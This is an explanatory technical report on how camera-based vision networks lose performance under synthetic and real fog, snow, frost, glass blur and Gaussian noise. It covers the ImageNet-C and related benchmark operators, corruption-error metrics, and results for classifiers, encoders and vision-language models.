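# Robustness of Vision Systems to Fog, Snow, Frost, Blur and Noise, and How Failures Are Mapped to Operating Conditions

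## What are weather corruptions, and what does robustness to them mean?

A camera-based vision system consists of a camera and a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled photographs by adjusting its internal numbers. The camera records each image as a grid of pixels with values for red, green and blue light, and the network uses these values to produce an answer, such as the position of a pedestrian or the outline of the road. Engineers train and test most of these networks on clear pictures. Fog, falling snow, ice on the lens and electrical noise in the sensor change the pixel values and make the network's answers worse, often on pictures that a person can still read easily. Researchers call such a change a corruption when it degrades the image but was not designed to fool a particular model. Robustness to corruptions is the degree to which a network keeps its performance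 when they occur.

Robustness matters in practice because some vehicles rely on cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to the agency, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and asked Tesla for more data that July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

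### Three vision tasks and their scores

An image classification network assigns one label to the whole picture. The usual score is top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured a top-1 error of 23.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on clean photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

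An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name what is in it. Evaluators compare each predicted box with the true one using intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have a ratio of 0.5, a common threshold for counting an object as found. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence required to report a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) averages these scores over all classes. A stricter version, common in research, also averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

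The third task, semantic segmentation, gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "person". Its standard score, mean intersection over union, applies the same overlap ratio to regions instead of boxes. For each class, evaluators divide the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then average the results over all classes. Better performance means higher mAP and mean intersection over union, and lower top-1 error.

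### Average performance and worst-case performance

A corruption is a function that turns a clean image *x* into a degraded image *c*(*x*) of the same scene. The correct answer *y* doesn't change, since a bus in fog is still a bus. Most of these functions have an adjustable severity level, usually a whole number from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, has 15 types of corruption at five levels each, for 75 combinations. Many of the functions are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

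Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier *f* as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

The inner term is the probability that the classifier correctly classifies an image drawn from the distribution *D* and altered by a particular corruption *c*. The outer term averages that probability over the set of corruptions *C*, weighting each by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in light fog and 40% of the time in dense fog, and light fog is nine times as common. Its robustness over the two is 76%, whereas equal weights would give 60%. ImageNet-C weights each type of corruption equally, so its scores rank models against one another but do not estimate accuracy in any given city's weather.

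Adversarial robustness, the better-known idea, is about the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a change added to the pixel values, and *b* is a small limit on its size. The minimum means that an adversary picks the most harmful change within that limit, usually a different one for each image. Such a change is typically invisible to people. The survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also depends on knowledge of a specific model. A corruption, by contrast, is easy to see and is the same whichever model receives the image.

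Robustness to weather corruptions does not guarantee robustness to adversarial changes, or the reverse. Dense fog alters an image far more than the small change δ an adversary is allowed, so a proof that a classifier withstands every such δ does not cover fog. A network that handles fog well may still fail on a tiny change computed to fool it. The two kinds of robustness are still related in practice. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on adversarial noise also improved robustness to common corruptions.

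An average can hide a total failure, which is a problem when assessing safety. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors on drone pictures of actors posing as lost or injured people. The detectors lost at most 11% of their recall under artificial rain but all of it under the strongest artificial loss of light, so a mean over the two conditions would describe neither. The detectors also failed without any sign to the operator, because a frame in which the system has missed everyone looks the same as a frame with nobody in it.

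### Air, glass and sensor

Weather can degrade an image in three places: the air, the glass in front of the sensor, and the sensor itself. Fog droplets and snowflakes lie between the camera and the object, and fog removes more contrast from a distant car than from a near one. Frost, water droplets and dirt collect on the lens or on a windscreen in front of it. They block or smear much the same part of every frame, regardless of how far away the objects are, until someone wipes or heats the glass. At the sensor, random errors in the pixel values, called noise, become noticeable when little light arrives.

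Researchers classify image degradations differently. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by origin. It places frost with fog and snow under the environment, followed by separate stages for the sensor and optics, image processing (such as compression), and data transfer faults. Grouping frost with fog and snow is reasonable because weather causes it. But Hendrycks and Dietterich describe frost as ice crystals on a lens or window, and its location matters more than its origin when setting an operating limit. Visibility distance describes fog well but is no use for an iced lens, which can spoil the image even in clear weather.

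Many weather studies include Gaussian noise and glass blur, although neither is weather. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting systems, uses it to represent read noise, the error that a sensor's electronics add when they read out the pixels. Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted pane. Becker and colleagues attribute both to the sensor and optics.

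Blur and noise appear alongside fog and snow partly because ImageNet-C contains all of them, so researchers who run the benchmark get the results together. A better reason is that bad weather often comes with poor light, which makes noise more prominent, and a wet or scratched windscreen scatters light in a way that glass blur roughly resembles. The comparison also helps with diagnosis, because a network that fails in fog but copes with noise has a different problem from one that fails in both. The resemblance has limits, however. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector which withstands a benchmark's artificial Gaussian blur may still fail when the blur comes from motion or poor focus, even if the pictures look alike.

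### Synthetic weather, real weather and distribution shift

Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from synthetic weather, which they compute and add to a clear photograph or render in a simulator. Real-weather images are ones that a camera recorded in actual fog, snow or frost. With synthetic weather, researchers can test the same street, with the same cars and labels, in clear conditions and at every severity level, so any fall in the score must come from the corruption. A photograph taken in real fog seldom has a clear version that matches it exactly. Traffic and daylight will also differ between a foggy photograph and a clear one of the same place, and without a matching pair researchers cannot compute measures of damage that compare an image with its clean original.

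An artificial effect may, however, leave out something that matters in the real one. Wang and colleagues concede that synthetic benchmarks may not cover all the variation found in practice, though they still recommend them as standard procedure. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's low-light experiments, detectors that failed in synthetic darkness also failed in real darkness, finding only 2 of the 759 people in 300 night photographs taken from drones. Training the detectors on milder synthetic darkness raised recall by between 0.06 and 0.19 at the harshest synthetic level, but the gain did not carry over to real night images.

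Both kinds of weather can produce a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use. Wang and colleagues count common corruptions as one form of it. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly. In its example, a system that reads street signs undergoes a distribution shift when its owner moves it to another country, where the signs and the language differ. The review treats a snowstorm in the original location as a rare sample from the same distribution. This distinction explains how a model can have an excellent average record and still be unsafe. If snow falls on two days a year, the images from those days hardly affect the average, in training or in testing, so evaluators have to test on snow deliberately.

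### Operating limits and severity levels

Engineers of automated vehicles deal with such conditions by declaring in advance where and when a system may operate. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including weather, in which an automated system is designed to work. For example, the US robotaxi company Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, includes all rain and fog, at any time of day or night, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway.

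The limit covers the whole vehicle, which also carries radar and laser sensors, and it describes the state of the road surface rather than the quality of the camera image. In general, then, a test of a vision network can inform an ODD but cannot determine it alone. A declared domain is also an outer boundary, within which the operator may be more cautious. Waymo reserves the right to restrict service in certain weather, and in November 2026 it suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of heavy rain and flooding. Several of its cars had stalled in a downpour the week before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

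Other operators state their limits in numbers. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) is a British Standards Institution specification also known as PAS 1883. It calls for rainfall in millimetres per hour and gives metres as the unit for visibility in fog and lux for light level. One of its worked examples, a trial of automated vehicles in a London park, allowed rain of up to 10 mm/h and light or moderate snow.

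A developer who wants to know whether a camera network is good enough for 10 mm/h of rain, or for fog with 100 metres of visibility, will find published results for "level 3", which has no physical unit. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of corrupted driving video, defines its five levels as 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a normalised scale from barely perceptible to severe. Levels also differ between software packages. Becker and colleagues found that level 3 can be barely measurable in one package and severe in another.

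Some recent benchmarks come closer to physical units. Vinaykumar and Kamasani express their three levels of darkness as exposure losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. They chose these values to span mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real incidents. The losses are also relative to the original photograph. The third level leaves about 1/22 of the light, but the equivalent in lux depends on how bright the original scene was.

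## How do the standard tests make fog, snow, frost, glass blur and noise?

ImageNet-C applies each type of corruption with its own small program, called an operator. The severity level selects the operator's numerical settings from a short list. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the code, and many software packages now include a version of it. The settings below come from the version in YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library, whose developers changed the original mainly to accept images of other sizes.

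Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Every operator ends by clipping its output to this range, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

| Operator | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Spread of the random values, σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass blur | Smoothing width (pixels) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
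| | Largest shift (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Number of passes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fog | Strength, *a* | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| | Decay of cloud detail, *r* | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Frost | Weight of the scene, *u* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| | Weight of the ice, *v* | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Snow | Mean of the random layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Spread of the random layer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
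| | Enlargement factor | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| | Threshold for a flake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | Streak radius (pixels) | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| | Streak spread (pixels) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| | Weight of the scene, *w* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

### Gaussian noise

The noise operator is the simplest of the five:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1)$$

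Here *x* is the original value, *x′* is the new one, and ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program draws a new ε for each of the three colour values in every pixel, so the result looks like coloured speckle.

Suppose a pixel on a dark coat has a value of 0.20. If ε is +1, the pixel becomes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 at level 1, which is still dark, and 0.20 + 0.38 = 0.58 at level 5, a mid-grey. If ε is −1, it becomes 0.12 at level 1 and −0.18 at level 5, which is clipped to 0. About 30% of draws turn this pixel completely black at level 5, compared with fewer than 1% at level 1. Because clipping removes the negative values, the pixel's mean value at level 5 is about 0.27, so heavy noise brightens dark areas on average.

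The operator adds noise with the same spread to dark and bright areas of the picture. In a camera, part of the noise comes from the random arrival of light and varies with brightness. ImageNet-C has a separate operator for this part, called shot noise. Neither operator darkens the picture to match the low light in which such noise usually appears.

At level 5, the highest severity in ImageNet-C, it is doubtful that images still show enough to identify the correct answer. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, excludes this level because the degradation often obscures the target object.

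### Glass blur

To make glass blur, the program first smooths the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It then swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, starting from the bottom right corner. Finally, it smooths the result again. At level 5, the neighbour can be up to four pixels away in each direction, and the program makes two passes over the image. At level 1, the neighbour is at most one pixel up and one pixel to the left, and in a quarter of the draws it is the pixel itself.

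For colour images, the line of code that should swap two pixels instead copies the neighbour's colour over the first pixel and leaves the neighbour unchanged, because NumPy, a numerical library, passes references to the stored values rather than the values themselves. The picture still looks scrambled, but some colours appear twice and others vanish.

The settings also rise unevenly. Level 2 allows a larger shift than level 1 but makes one pass instead of two. It alters the picture slightly less than level 1 does, according to two of the three image-quality metrics that Becker and colleagues applied.

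The glass blur operator applies one strength to the whole frame and leaves no clear patches, whereas a scratched or wet windscreen usually distorts some parts of the view more than others.

### Fog

The fog operator needs a cloud, which it makes with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of generating natural-looking random textures. The program begins with an empty square grid and a single value that serves for all four corners, then fills in the rest as follows:

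1. It sets the centre of the square to the average of the four corners plus a random amount.
2. It sets the midpoint of each side to the average of the four nearest known points plus another random amount. These four points form a diamond, which gives the algorithm half of its name.
3. The grid now consists of smaller squares. The program halves the spacing, reduces the range of the random amounts and repeats both steps until every point has a value.

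The side of the grid has to be a power of two, so for a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, the program makes a 256 by 256 map in eight rounds and crops it. It then rescales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

The early rounds create broad banks of fog and the later ones add wisps. The strength of the wisps depends on the decay setting *r*, because the range of the random amounts shrinks by a factor of *r*² in each round. At level 1, each round is a quarter as strong as the one before, so the cloud is smooth. At level 5, each round is about half as strong as the one before, so the cloud is much more ragged. The severity level changes the texture of the fog as well as its thickness. Between levels 3 and 4 it changes only the texture, since the overall fog strength stays at 2.5.

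The program combines the cloud value *P* with the photograph by adding and rescaling:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{m+a}\,(x+aP)\right)$$

The letter *m* stands for the brightest value anywhere in the photograph, which is usually close to 1. With *m* = 1 the formula becomes

$$x'=t\,x+(1-t)\,P,\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+a}$$

Each new pixel is a mixture of scene and cloud, and *t* is the scene's share. That share is 40% at level 1, 33% at level 2, 29% at levels 3 and 4, and 25% at level 5.

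Even the mildest fog in ImageNet-C removes 60% of the contrast between neighbouring objects. Under a cloud value of 0.5, the same coat pixel, at 0.20, becomes 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 at level 1 and 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425 at level 5. A pale wall behind the coat, at 0.80, becomes 0.62 at level 1 and 0.575 at level 5. The difference between coat and wall therefore shrinks from 0.60 in the clear picture to 0.24 at level 1 and 0.15 at level 5.

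The formula doesn't include distance, so at level 5 a pedestrian 5 metres away and a lorry 200 metres away both keep 25% of their contrast. In real fog the pedestrian would be almost clear and the lorry might be invisible. ImageNet-C fog therefore makes detection unusually hard close to the camera and possibly easy far away, and the score does not show which effect is larger.

The cloud texture also makes the fog unrealistic, because the operator darkens the image where *P* is close to 0. At level 5, the pale wall there darkens from 0.80 to 0.20. Daytime fog scatters light towards the camera and makes dark objects look paler, so these dark patches look more like drifting smoke.

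### Frost

Frost is the only one of the five that uses photographs of the real thing. The program picks a picture of ice at random, cuts out a piece the size of the image and adds the two together:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(u\,x+v\,F)$$

*F* is the value of the ice photograph at that pixel. The two weights add up to 1.4 at the first three levels and 1.35 at the last two, so the program brightens most pictures, and pale areas clip to white. At level 1 the scene keeps its full weight and the program adds the ice on top. By level 5 the scene's weight has dropped to 60%. Level 4 differs from level 3 only in making the scene slightly dimmer.

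The code lists six ice photographs but picks only from the first five, so five images supply the frost for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.frost*, from the more recent TorchUncertainty library, also describes a set of five JPEG images. Random cropping adds some variety, but a frost score still mostly reflects how well a network performs on five particular patterns of ice. Adding more photographs of scenes would not change this, because the ice would remain the same.

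The operator also leaves the scene behind the ice sharp, because it adds the ice on top without simulating how ice crystals on a lens bend and scatter light.

### Snow

Snow takes the most steps. The program first makes a single-colour layer of random values from a bell curve, using the mean and spread in the table. It enlarges the middle of this layer so that single grains grow into blobs, then sets everything below the threshold to 0, which leaves isolated flakes. Finally, it smears the flakes into streaks along a direction chosen at random for each image, producing a layer called *S*.

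The next step whitens the scene, and the last adds the flakes twice, once as they are and once rotated by 180 degrees (*S*₁₈₀), which fills the picture without changing the direction of the streaks:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(w\,x+(1-w)\max(x,\;1.5g+0.5)+S+S_{180}\big)$$

Here *g* is the brightness of the pixel in a black-and-white version of the image. Whitening affects pale objects most. With no flake in front of it, the dark coat at 0.20 rises to 0.32 at level 1 and 0.47 at level 5, so it remains distinguishable. Greys become pure white above 0.82 at level 1 and above about 0.63 at level 5, where a white van in front of an overcast sky would lose its outline completely.

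Flake size and number do not increase steadily with the snow level. Flakes are smaller at level 2 than at level 1, largest at level 4, and smaller again at level 5. Level 3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which produces fewer but much brighter flakes than level 2. In the random layer before enlargement, about 16% of values pass the threshold at level 2 and 12% at level 3.

As with fog, ImageNet-C's snow operator has no information about distance, so it enlarges every flake in an image by the same factor and whitens near and far objects alike. In a real snowfall, flakes near the lens look large and blurred, while distant ones merge into a haze that hides the background. The operator also doesn't cover the road or lane markings with snow, which a driving system would have to deal with in most snowfalls.

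### Different image sizes, different copies and video

Several of the settings are in pixels, so their effect depends on the size of the image. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, an installable package of the operators, expects an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A shift of four pixels covers nearly 2% of that image's width but only 0.2% of the width of a 2,048-pixel-wide street photograph. The same ImageNet settings therefore produce a much weaker glass blur on the larger image at the same level.

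YAMLE has separate settings for images of up to 32 pixels. Their noise has a σ of 0.04 at level 1 and 0.10 at level 5, so the strongest noise falls between levels 1 and 2 for ImageNet. Their strongest fog has a strength of 1.5, which is level 1 for ImageNet.

Ordinary programming changes can also make copies of the code behave differently. YAMLE still lists the ImageNet settings for fog and frost, but both functions stop with an error on a 224-pixel image. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can regenerate the corrupted ImageNet images with fixed random numbers, so that repeated runs give the same result. Its version notes list a correction to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, so images made before and after it may not match. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the original benchmark's pictures with Gaussian noise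 also have slight compression damage. A developer who compares a new result with a published one should check that both used the same files.

Some toolkits offer similar corruptions but differ from the standard tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox*, part of a testing toolkit from Singapore, includes fog, snow, glass blur and Gaussian noise at five levels each, but no frost.

None of the five operators was written for video. Each run draws new random numbers, so if an engineer applied the operators to every frame of a film, the fog would change shape completely from one frame to the next and snowflakes would flicker instead of falling. Drawing new numbers for each frame is roughly right for sensor noise, much of which does change between frames, but it is wrong for frost and glass blur. A system that combines information over time could recover an object by averaging several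 frames of flickering frost, whereas real ice would hide the same part of the view in all of them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short, video-like sequences. In its snow sequences, each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. ImageNet-P has no such sequences for fog, frost or glass blur.

### The extension to object detection

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the 15 ImageNet-C operators to images of any size and applied them at all five levels to the detection datasets PASCAL VOC and COCO (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes recorded from a car). The resulting benchmarks are PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The weather operators don't move anything in the picture, so the original bounding boxes remain valid.

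Michaelis and colleagues intended the benchmark's 15 corruptions only for testing, because they wanted to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it was not trained on. They set aside four others, including Gaussian blur and spatter, for developers to use while adjusting a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise discourage training on ImageNet-C. A detector trained on the simulated fog may learn the specific patterns produced by the diamond-square algorithm, and its test score would then be a poor measure of how it handles other fog.

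The fog in Cityscapes-C still doesn't get thicker with distance. This matters more for street scenes than for most ImageNet photographs, which often show one object at close range. A street view can contain a parked car a few metres away and a junction far down the road.

### 3D Common Corruptions

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, set out to correct this. They objected that ImageNet-C modifies the whole image uniformly, which produces pictures that are unlikely to occur in the real world. Their benchmark has 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Fog follows the standard optical model:

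$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

In this formula *x* is a position in the image, *R* is the clean picture and *I* the foggy one. *A* is the brightness of the light that the fog scatters into the camera, *d* is the distance to the object at *x*, and β is the extinction coefficient, which sets what fraction of the light the fog removes per metre. As in the ImageNet-C formula, the image combines a scene share *t* and a fog share 1 − *t*, but here *t* falls with distance. With β at 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The fog is also even, without the patches that the diamond-square cloud creates.

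Kar and colleagues took distances from datasets that include the depth of every pixel. For ordinary photographs, they used MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single picture. They checked the estimates on 1,280 corrupted images of scenes with known depth. A vision model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. That is good enough to compare models, but the fog in an individual image may still have the wrong thickness where MiDaS misjudges the distance.

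Kar and colleagues' benchmark keeps the five severity levels of ImageNet-C. For each corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted the strength until the average structural similarity (SSIM) at each level matched that of the counterpart. SSIM is an image-quality metric that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in the degraded image and the clean original. This matching makes the two benchmarks comparable, but it also means that the new severity scale, like the old one, has no physical unit.

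Most of the starter dataset's roughly one million images show indoor scenes, which makes its fog levels even harder to apply to roads. Removing three quarters of an object's contrast across 5 metres of a room requires a β of about 0.28 per metre. Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with computed fog, as a check, and its densest fog has a β of 0.02 per metre. Engineers who want road fog would do better to set β themselves, which the published code allows.

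Kar and colleagues also made the noise more realistic. Their low-light corruption darkens the picture, then adds noise from the random arrival of light and from the camera's electronics. But the benchmark has no new version of snow, frost or glass blur, and the evidence for its realism is limited. They compared 200 of their images with output from Adobe After Effects, a professional effects program, and found that a model's errors on the two correlated at 0.80. Those images tested focus blur, and After Effects is also a synthetic method, so the comparison does not establish that the benchmark's fog resembles real fog.

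### DRIVE-C

*DRIVE-C* adapts the ImageNet-C approach to video filmed from a car. Its creator, Shiva Aher, recorded the source videos in Michigan on two days in April 2026, with an action camera behind the windscreen. Aher took ten clean clips from these videos, each 128 frames long, or a little over four seconds. Applying twelve corruptions at five levels to each clip produced 600 degraded clips, each aligned pixel by pixel with its clean original. The files also record the settings used for every clip, such as fog brightness or rain angle, so other researchers can recreate it.

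The selection reflects driving conditions more closely than ImageNet-C does. It includes rain, glare and low light as well as fog and snow, plus a lens-occlusion effect that imitates droplets or debris, but it leaves out frost and glass blur. The dataset paper describes its fog as homogeneous scattering and its snow as particles of varying brightness, while the noise is still Gaussian and added to each pixel. It mentions changes to suit the geometry and timing of car cameras but gives no formulas, and it does not specify whether a snowflake follows a continuous path from frame to frame. Researchers who want to test a system that tracks objects over time would need to check this in the code first.

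*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) used estimated depth to add fog and defocus blur to street images. The method can also combine two effects in one image if they are physically compatible, so heavy rain never appears with heavy snow. Each DRIVE-C clip has only one effect, although real rain often comes with drops on the lens.

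DRIVE-C labels each clip with a health score between 0 and 1, called the Global Sensor Health Index. For a single corruption of severity *s*, the score is (1 − *s*) raised to a power that depends on the type of damage. With Aher's published weights, fog at the top severity of 0.75 scores about 0.16 and sensor noise about 0.23. The formula uses only the chosen settings, without measuring the images or testing a detector on them, so the scores are useful as consistent labels, but a low score is not evidence that a camera has become unsafe.

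The dataset is also small, with only ten scenes, six of them urban. All three night scenes are urban and fall in the test half, so lighting could cause a difference between the development and test results. Every source clip shows sunny or cloudy weather, so the roads stay dry and the traffic behaves normally however much snow the program adds.

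## How much performance do models lose, and under which corruptions?

Some corruptions are harder than others for every network. To put the 15 types in ImageNet-C on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE):

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=100\times\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

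Here $\bar E_c(f)$ is the top-1 error of network *f* on corruption *c*, averaged over the five severity levels. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, and lower scores are better. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average score over the 15 corruption types.

A network can achieve a low mCE simply by being accurate on all pictures, clear ones included. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting the error on clean pictures first:

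$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c(f)=100\times\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types. mCE and relative mCE can move in opposite directions, as in these invented figures. For simplicity, each network's average error is the same for every corruption type.

| | Clean error | Error under corruption | Increase | mCE | Relative mCE |
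|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 80% | 36 points | 100 | 100 |
| Older network | 30% | 66% | 36 points | 82.5 | 100 |
| Newer network | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 75 | 111 |

The newer network makes fewer mistakes than the older one on both clear and corrupted pictures, so its mCE is better. Its relative mCE is worse because its accuracy drops more when conditions worsen. The newer network is still the better choice for use in fog, but its results in clear weather are a poorer guide to its results in fog than the older network's are. Relative mCE is useless alone, because a network that misclassifies every picture has no accuracy to lose and scores 0.

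### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real networks. The table gives their results for four networks on the five corruptions this report covers.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 | 98 | 89 | 86 | 75 |
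| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 87 | 91 | 86 | 84 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 89 | 78 | 75 | 66 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures, but its mCE was only 23% lower. Many of AlexNet's successors had a worse relative mCE than AlexNet itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains under corruption came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed. Clean accuracy does not fully explain mCE, however, since ResNet-18 makes more errors than VGG-19 on clean pictures but has a lower mCE.

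ResNet-50's scores of 89 on glass blur and 66 on fog are its errors as percentages of AlexNet's. They show that networks had improved least on glass blur and most on fog, but they do not establish that glass blur is harder than fog. For example, if AlexNet got 90% of noisy pictures and 80% of glass-blurred ones wrong, a network with corruption errors of 80 on noise and 89 on glass blur would get about 72% of the noisy pictures and 71% of the blurred ones wrong. Because AlexNet's error cannot exceed 100%, ResNet-50's average error in ImageNet-C fog was at most 66%.

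### Large pretrained encoders

Many vision systems now start from an encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Developers train the encoder once on a huge collection of images, then add a small component for each task. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder with about seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its developers left the encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output using clean ImageNet pictures, and tested the two together on ImageNet-C.

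DINOv3 was the most robust encoder in the comparison. On the ImageNet-C measure, where lower is better, it scored below SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, which scored 30.0. DINOv3 was slightly less accurate than SigLIP 2 on clean validation pictures, so two encoders with nearly equal clean accuracy can still differ under corruption, as VGG-19 and ResNet-18 did in 2019. The score combines all 15 corruptions and does not show which ones remain hard.

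*NEO* (2025) reports separate results for glass blur and snow on two sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a set of small patches. The smaller network's absolute accuracy on ImageNet pictures was 22.9% with glass blur and 43.6% with snow. The larger network's was 44.8% with glass blur and 66.3% with snow. Both networks scored about 21 points lower on glass blur than on snow. Moving to the larger network added about 22 points on each corruption, while the best of eight methods for adjusting a network to the corrupted pictures during the test added at most 5 points.

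Gaussian noise also remains difficult for CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and that many current systems are built on. *SwordBench* reports that CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from noise level 3. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), a CLIP model that used an established method to adapt to incoming pictures reached 37.0% accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions at level 5. Adding a second encoder, DINOv2, raised this to 48.2%.

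*Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compared frost with noise by testing a small version of DINOv3 on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of 32-pixel pictures in ten categories. At severity level 2, accuracy was about 42% under Gaussian noise and more than 60% under frost. The gap is striking because the noise settings for such small pictures are much milder than those for ImageNet. However, results from a small encoder on tiny pictures are only weak evidence about the largest models.

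A model that is accurate on clean pictures can also be very sensitive to corruption. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP with SigLIP and ALIGN, two other encoders trained on captioned pictures, in six areas of use. ALIGN had the highest clean accuracy in a test of recognising people, but slight noise reduced its accuracy almost to chance. CLIP had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) in all six areas.

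### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 corruptions at low, medium and high severity, plus seven simple changes such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 conditions. The main comparison covers nine models.

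On 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding, the nine models averaged 88% correct with clean pictures. Mild glass blur lowered that average by 8.1 points, whereas the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The models answered about 41% of the questions correctly with no picture, so clean pictures added about 47 points, and mild glass blur removed roughly a sixth of that gain.

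Even at high severity, fog, snow, frost, Gaussian noise and glass blur each reduced the models' performance less than turning the image upside down did. Saxena and colleagues set their own severity scale, so their "low" is not equivalent to level 1 of ImageNet-C. An image clear enough for choosing among a few answers may also be too degraded for locating a pedestrian.

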